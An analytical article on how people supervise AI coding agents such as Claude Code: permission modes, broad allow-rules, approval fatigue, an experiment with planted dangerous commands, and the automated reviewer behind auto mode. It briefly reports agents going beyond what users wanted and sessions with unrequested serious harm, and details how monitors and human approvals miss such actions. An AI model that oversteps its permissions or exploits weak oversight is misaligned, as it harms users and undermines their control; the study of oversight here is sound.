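According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent in Manual mode reads files freely but shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can approve the single action or choose one of several ways to see fewer prompts.

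| What she chooses | What the agent then does without asking her |
|---|---|
| Approve once | That action only |
| Add an allow-rule | Every command that fits the rule |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project and runs common file commands, such as copying and moving |
| Auto mode | Almost everything, unless a second AI model blocks it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no review |

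Users can widen an agent's permissions in the middle of a task, when they most want to get rid of the prompt. The prompt for a shell command may include an option to approve the command and, with the same click, switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews later commands. Another option tells the agent not to ask again. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide, that choice lasts for the whole project for shell commands but only until the end of the session for file edits.

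An allow-rule can be much broader than it looks. A rule for a code-formatting program does little harm, but one for any Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options spare users interruptions but silently widen what the agent may do.

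Permission prompts often give the programmer little to judge by. The same paper observes that most show a raw command on one line, while prompts for file edits can show the old and new text together. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in the script, which she would have to open to check.

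### From 20% to 40% of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

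Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be better supervision, because someone who follows the whole task may notice a misunderstanding that no single command would reveal. Programmers can also test the result before they release it.

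People may instead tire of the prompts, turn them off and stop the agent only when it is visibly stuck, which would be less reassuring but would fit the same figures. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

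Interruptions are also rare enough that many sessions must have none. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, the typical session had about four turns. If interruptions occurred independently across turns, 19% of new users' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions would contain at least one. Interruptions probably cluster in troublesome sessions, which would make both shares smaller.

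The two averages also don't show that the same people turn off prompts and watch closely. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40% of sessions and never interrupt them, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. The overall interruption rate would still be 9%, even though nobody was supervising the automatic sessions.

Data from Anthropic employees provide some evidence that people had good reason to supervise the agent less. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic employees are not typical users. To tell whether people delegated sensibly or out of habit, researchers would also need to count the errors that users missed.

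### Who reaches 750 sessions

Only some of the people who start reach 750 sessions. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 always use automatic approval while 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave and everyone else stays, the share of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anybody changing their behaviour. Real users do change, and Anthropic's curve probably reflects both that change and other users leaving, in unknown proportions.

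Users who reached 750 sessions were exceptionally heavy users. The study was published 152 days after the earliest sign-up date, so they averaged about five sessions a day. Such frequent users have more reason to turn off permission prompts, and have probably had better results with the agent than people who gave up early.

Users with bad early experiences are the most likely to be missing from the right-hand side of the curve, because the hot stove effect may keep them away after a few failures. Anthropic's study of expertise suggests that these users may be novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 19% of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A beginner who gets nothing from her first attempts has little reason to return, although giving up on a session isn't the same as giving up on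 the product.

Selection could also make the remaining users look more cautious than the original group, if people who turn off the prompts early are more likely to lose files and quit. Surveys of current users also miss those who quit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which asked developers about their practices in August and September 2026, acknowledges that its results don't describe people who stopped using agents.

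A user's 750th session also comes months after her first and may involve a better model. If she gives the agent more freedom, she may simply be responding accurately to the improvement. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session, record when they leave, and compare users who have different amounts of experience with the same model.

### The same reviewers over time

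Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed individual people using data from outside Anthropic. The data came from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and covered pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they join a project's main code. The study included 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. They wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

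The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early period of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late period. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%. The difference is larger between the first and last tenth of the reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Returned with a request for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
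| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The comparison is between each reviewer's own early and late periods, so the departure of cautious people cannot explain the increase. But the increase may be uncommon among people who review fewer than ten agent pull requests, including those who gave up on agents early. The increase was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. The 3.8-point increase for Devin could be due to chance, and the Codex and Cursor groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

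Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers write them mostly when they find something to discuss, so if the agents' code improved, they would approve more and comment less while reading just as carefully.

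Their other comparisons don't rule out better code as the cause either. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became less strict in general, but the rates would also diverge this way if the agents had improved. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but size is a poor measure of quality. The researchers also attribute the trend to reviewers' experience rather than the passage of time, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so a statistical model can separate the two only weakly. They acknowledge that all four agents received updates during 2025 and that they had no direct measure of code quality. A count of the faults later found in approved changes would help settle the question.

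The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the requests probably waited longer in a queue, since reviewers are unlikely to have spent the extra hours reading code.

Data from other companies that use Claude Code shows how long people leave it alone, but not whether this changes with experience. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage records from a software vendor's clients with their GitHub activity. It classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of that difference follows from the definition, because two minutes of typing take up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a ninety-minute one. Some of the longest turns were also mostly spent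 waiting for automated tests to finish, so a long turn doesn't necessarily mean that the user delegated a large task.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex. It calls this approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

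The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If three commands in 100 should be refused, a perfectly careful user approves the other 97, and Anthropic agrees that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Whether a user is careful depends on which commands she refuses.

Even a reviewer who never got tired would probably reject more plans than commands. A plan describes the whole approach in words, whereas the permission prompt for a command may show one cryptic line. A programmer can also reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, and revising it at that stage takes little effort.

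Other evidence does suggest that people approve without much thought. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found in a screening questionnaire that only 3 of 16 agent users read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Agent developers should therefore not treat repeated approval of a command as evidence that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

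Many users also give permission in advance. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Rules that allow any command accounted for 5%, and rules for programs such as Python, which allow nearly as much, accounted for another 43%. If these are all shares of active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

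Such rules stay in force after the annoyance that prompted them has passed. A programmer who allows all Python commands to get through a dull series of tests has also allowed any Python command the agent tries to run next month. She may have done this without trusting the agent any more than before.

Users who turn off permission prompts can interrupt the agent more often yet intervene less overall, because they no longer refuse actions at prompts. Suppose each turn brings five prompts and a user refuses 3% of them. She stops the agent at a prompt in about 14% of turns and, like a new user, interrupts it in about another 5%. If she turns the prompts off and interrupts 9% of turns, she stops the agent about half as often as before. The number of prompts is invented, and some refusals correct only minor details.

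### A planted dangerous command

The August announcement also described an experiment on approval fatigue. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

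Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the planted command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the automated reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer, which suggests that the late commands were no harder to recognise than the early ones.

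Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had kept to the early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Most testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, found the command hard to understand, or seen no reason to care.

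Whether more prompts caused the drop from 17% to 5% depends on how the vendor chose when to show the planted prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say the choice was random. If it was, the testers who had seen 50 prompts should have been much like those who had seen five. But if the vendor showed it after a fixed time, the fastest clickers would have got through the most prompts by then, and the comparison would partly be between hasty and careful people. The figures for 750 sessions have the same problem on a larger scale.

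The announcement also leaves out how many testers had seen 50 or more prompts. If there were 100, five caught the command, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That whole range is below 17%, but the size of the decline would be uncertain.

The artificial setting probably lowered the rate of refusal. Testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command wiped out the project, and approving it may have been the quickest way to finish a paid task. A programmer with three weeks of unsaved work on her machine has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt doesn't guarantee that users will check the command, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

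Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and in the same announcement it advertised that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. In his blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

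The experiment compares auto mode with inattentive people. Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering account that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company conceded there that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Records of real use don't settle the comparison between manual approval and auto mode, though they are less artificial. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. And if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the percentage of flagged sessions with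 serious harm will be lower there even if auto mode prevents no harm.

### When the developer changes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through Anthropic's API kept manual approval for the time being. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automated review would also become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

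Once auto mode replaced manual approval as the default, users had to change a setting to get approval prompts rather than to avoid them. Suppose 90% of users keep the default. Then 10% would work without prompts on the first day under manual approval and 90% under auto mode, even though they trusted the agent equally in both cases. Growth in the agent's autonomy after the change is therefore no longer evidence that users have come to trust it more.

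The old default also affects the February figures, because new users started with manual approval. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% may only reflect the time people took to find a setting they had wanted all along. Anthropic makes this point and adds that the default may also explain part of the change in how people supervise.

Auto mode also differs from the full automatic approval of February because the user delegates the task to one AI model and the approval of its actions to another. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode even narrows the agent's permissions for some users, because it suspends their broadest allow-rules while it is on. A programmer who used to start every session in bypass mode would see no more prompts than before, but her agent would no longer act entirely without review.

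In other products, settings can be just as unreliable a guide to what the user has decided. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude app set to ask for approval, an automated reviewer sometimes approved actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. In Codex, turning on automated review applied it to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's automated checks appeared to refuse actions that the user had permitted. Records of settings alone would therefore misstate what the Claude and ChatGPT users had delegated.

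Developers can also change how much access a single click grants. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a permission system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary. In the ordinary version, the same choice gives the agent unrestricted use of the tool. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash, but each choice granted less. They did so because the product had made trust less risky, so the higher count does not show that they had become more trusting.

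Researchers can still learn from users who change the default setting. A user who switches from auto mode to manual approval after the agent deletes the wrong file is reacting to a failure, and one who moves to bypass mode after months without trouble has deliberately given up a safeguard. To measure the effect of the default itself, Anthropic could compare people who signed up just before 14 August with people who signed up just after. It would need to track everyone in both groups, including those who soon stopped using the agent.

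## Surveys, interviews and accounts of incidents

A log can record that a programmer turned off her permission prompts in March, but not whether she did so because the agent had been reliable or because she had a deadline. Researchers can ask her, though she may misremember what she delegated a year ago or describe a habit as a deliberate decision.

### How engineers describe their own progress

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Many said they had started with simple tasks and gradually handed over harder ones. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for routes where only the last mile was unfamiliar, and now even for the daily commute. The engineer had first used Claude for database queries in SQL, a language they didn't know,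 while still writing their own code in Python, which they knew.

Delegating unfamiliar work first makes sense because help saves the most time there, but errors in such work are also the hardest to notice. The novices who judged insect labels overestimated the classifier, probably because they missed many of its errors. Similarly, an engineer who can't read SQL well may count a flawed query as a success and delegate Python work because of that apparent success.

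Other engineers preferred to use Claude for work they knew well, so that they could check it. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, the kind a talented junior engineer might make. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Two people can therefore expand what they delegate equally fast, even if one has much better evidence for doing so than the other.

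The engineers tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, that would do little harm if done wrong, or that bored them. The first two criteria are sensible precautions, but boredom has nothing to do with how reliable the system is. On average, people said that 44% of their work with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. Most kept high-level design for themselves, though many expected to delegate more of it as the models improved.

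Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. The questionnaire's answer bands are also wide. The lowest band for the share people expect to delegate fully in a year's time is 0–20%, which groups people who expect to delegate nothing with those who expect to delegate almost a fifth of their work.

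Anthropic also compared internal records of Claude Code from February and August 2025, 200,000 transcripts in all.

| Average per transcript | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |

The share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. These figures fit what the engineers said about harder tasks and less supervision. But better models could explain part of the change, as they could in the records of Claude Code's other users. Different teams may also have started using the tool in the meantime.

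A more basic limitation is that the interviews can't show how often an early failure stops people from widening their delegation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, interviewed the first 53 of its employees who responded, and the survey was not anonymous. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond, and an employee who tried Claude for a week and gave up would have had no progression to describe. The study is still good evidence that people widen their delegation step by step, and of how they explain it.

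Some engineers worried that they would lose the skills they need to supervise Claude. One worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to use AI safely for important tasks. Others occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it.

### Trusting a system with known faults

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They clearly pointed out its imperfections but had still come to trust it.

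Someone who can list a system's faults may have well-calibrated trust in it, since she knows where to check and can reasonably rely on it elsewhere. But an interview doesn't show whether she does check in those places, or whether she has missed other faults, including the most important ones.

Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system hindered trust because they made the system harder for the experts to understand and control. An update can have this effect even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose an invoice system used to make 10 errors in every 100 invoices, all on handwritten ones, so the manager checked only those. After an update it makes only 4 errors in every 100, but they are equally likely on any invoice. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten and she still checks only those, more than three errors in every 100 invoices would get through on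 average, up from none before the update.

The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. A planner might, for example, reject the fastest route because it would give a tired driver another late finish. A researcher who scored her only on delivery times would conclude that she relied on the system too little, when she might be making a good decision about something the system doesn't take into account.

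*When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) draws on interviews and almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. It found that workers deliberately overruled the algorithm's forecasts, partly because they had information from the shop floor that it lacked and partly for reasons of craft that had little to do with economic efficiency.

In both cases, the people who overrode the algorithm supplied the reasons. Zara's managers could also have given reasons for cutting prices, yet the software's prices seem to have earned more on average. To tell a well-informed override from a stubborn one, researchers would need to compare the results of overriding the algorithm with those of following it, including results its designers left out, such as driver fatigue.

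de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, counts the logistics study among a growing number that follow trust over repeated interactions, but notes that such studies don't show whether people keep their capacity for independent judgement. An expert could trust a planning system to exactly the right degree and still be slowly losing the ability to plan without it.

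### Six months at one campus

Interviews about the past depend on memory. A panel study avoids this by asking the same questions several times. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German campus in three waves, two to three months apart.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 21 | 36 | 23 |
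| Use AI daily | 52.4% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| Use AI for routine work | 19.0% | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Can solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Can check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Reliability of AI, from 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

All the figures are self-reported. The share of participants who used AI to come up with ideas fell from 66.7% to 47.8%, while the share who used it for research rose from 52.4% to 82.6%. The share who used it for problems they considered complex hardly changed.

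Hümmer and colleagues find it worrying that people used AI most for difficult problems just as they became less sure that they could check the answers. Daily use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The number who doubted their ability to check answers rose from 3 of 21 in the first wave to 7 of 22 in the last, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran no significance tests and call their findings exploratory.

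Some participants also dropped out between waves and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. If the newcomers used ChatGPT more and were less confident in mathematics, the percentages could have changed this way even if nobody's habits or abilities did. With so few participants, replacing four or five people can move a figure by 20 percentage points.

A loss of confidence might also be an improvement. Only 47.8% of participants correctly answered the hardest of four mathematics problems, which asked them to maximise a profit under several constraints, so anyone who had been sure they could check such answers had reason to become less sure. The question about checking may also have confused some people. In the third wave, everyone said they could solve simple problems alone, but only 86.4% said they could check the answers, although someone who can solve a problem can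 check an answer by solving it again.

The best evidence of overreliance comes from that hardest problem. In the third wave, 93.8% of those who rated the answer thought it was correct, which the researchers contrast with the 47.8% accuracy. The two percentages describe different groups, because only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem rated the answer. With 23 participants, 93.8% can only mean 15 people out of 16, and the accuracy figure fits 11 correct answers out of 23. Even if all 11 came from the 16 who used ChatGPT, at least 4 of the 15 who thought the answer was correct were wrong.

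A few people probably accepted a wrong answer and believed it was right, which is overreliance if the error was ChatGPT's and not their own. The panel can't show that this became more common over the six months. For that, researchers would have to follow the same people and record which of ChatGPT's wrong answers they accepted in each wave. The participants also lost nothing if they got the invented profit wrong.

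### More use and less trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger survey of tens of thousands of developers every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use of AI tools had risen even as trust in them had fallen. According to The Decoder (2025), 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% in 2024, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%. A common complaint was that the code was "almost right, but not quite".

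About 78% were using AI, excluding those who only planned to. If the figures for use and trust cover the same people, at least 45 in 100 developers used AI tools without saying that they trusted the tools' accuracy. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that even more respondents, 87%, were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents.

People can sensibly use a tool they don't trust if checking its work is quick. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a function herself, or 15 minutes to get one from an AI system and test it. If the test fails, she writes the function herself. When she expects the system to succeed 80% of the time, she expects the task to take 27 minutes on average. If her estimate drops to 60%, that rises to 39 minutes. Trying the system first saves her time on average as long as her estimate is above 25%. A large drop in trust may therefore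 leave her use unchanged, and her use may even grow if the tool also becomes cheaper or more convenient.

Delegating more tasks can itself reduce trust. If a system is right on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of harder ones, someone who gives it only easy tasks sees it fail on one in 20. If she adds an equal number of harder tasks, it fails on more than one in six overall. She may then report less trust, even though the system works as well as before.

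The people who answer may also change. Suppose 50 of 100 developers use AI and 30 of those users trust it. A year later, 30 more developers have started using it, perhaps because their employers expect it, and 6 of these new users trust it. The share of users who trust AI has fallen from 60% to 45%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Stack Overflow's published percentages can't separate these explanations, because the survey doesn't follow individual developers from year to year.

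The 2026 survey's questions about trust were more useful because they were more specific. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of the respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% were willing to trust it with important decisions. These answers suggest that the earlier question about accuracy in general had combined two attitudes. A developer who lets AI draft a test but would never let it choose a database can't easily say whether she trusts it in general.

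This stated policy is close to case-by-case calibration. Developers may not follow it, because people don't always check even when they can, as the experiment with planted dangerous commands showed. In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, calls developers' scepticism a critical safeguard, but it works as one only when it leads someone to find an error.

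The latest figures from Stack Overflow's developer survey don't show clearly whether use of AI tools is still growing. In 2025, 21.5% of respondents were not using them, including those who planned to start. TechRadar reports 17.2% for 2026. But according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow changed the question. It used to ask about use in the "development process", and now asks about use in the respondent's role at work and includes agents. Stack Overflow also recruits volunteers for the survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so developers who now take all their questions to a chatbot are less likely to see it.

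IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. More than half of the working developers who used coding agents had done over 60% of their development tasks with them in the past month. The survey also found that 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. This supports the idea that people can delegate a great deal without trusting the result, although time spent on review doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

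Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% thought the AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Both groups could be right, because a beginner's own code is usually worse. Beginners would then have good reason to accept more of the AI's work, but they would also be less able to spot its mistakes.

### After a serious failure

Employers also decide how much to delegate. Libnanews reports that Uber attributes more than 70% of its requests for code changes to agents but still provides for human approval. When an agent fails badly, an organisation can withdraw the agent's permissions for everyone at once, including people who have never seen it fail. It can also restore them in stages and decide in advance what evidence it needs for each stage.

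OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that it paused internal access to a model and later restored limited access with monitoring. Restoring limited access avoids the hot stove effect because the organisation can see how the system performs while reducing the harm an error can do.

The evidence from such a trial is easy to overrate. Suppose a company lets an agent back into a small part of its work and sees no serious failure in 500 tasks. It can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than about 0.6% of tasks. If the monitor detects only half of them, that figure rises to about 1.2%. With full access, the agent might do 10,000 tasks a month, and even a 0.6% limit would allow up to 60 serious failures a month. So the company would need either a much longer trial or safeguards that make each failure less harmful, such as backups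 that the agent can't delete.

A period without failures after a company restores access doesn't prove that the new safeguards worked. If the original failure was of a kind that occurs once in 20,000 tasks, the next 2,000 tasks would pass without another about 90% of the time even if the company had changed nothing. The lack of failures also doesn't prove that the restrictions were necessary. A company that restored too little access would also report no failures, and the work its staff did by hand in the meantime would not appear in the account.

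Published accounts are also a poor guide to how often organisations narrow an AI system's scope after an incident and then widen it again in stages. Companies choose which incidents to describe, and those that soon restored full access or abandoned the system for good have little reason to write about it. An account like OpenAI's shows that an organisation can respond in stages, but only a record of every incident at many organisations would show how common this is.

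Commercial pressure may shorten the stages. De Jong argues that steps that slow people down are hard to keep up in workplaces that reward speed, especially when competitors offer the same help without the delay. His argument concerns prompts that make professionals reflect on AI advice, but it applies equally to approvals that a company adds after an incident, because they take time every day and the failure they guard against may not recur for years.
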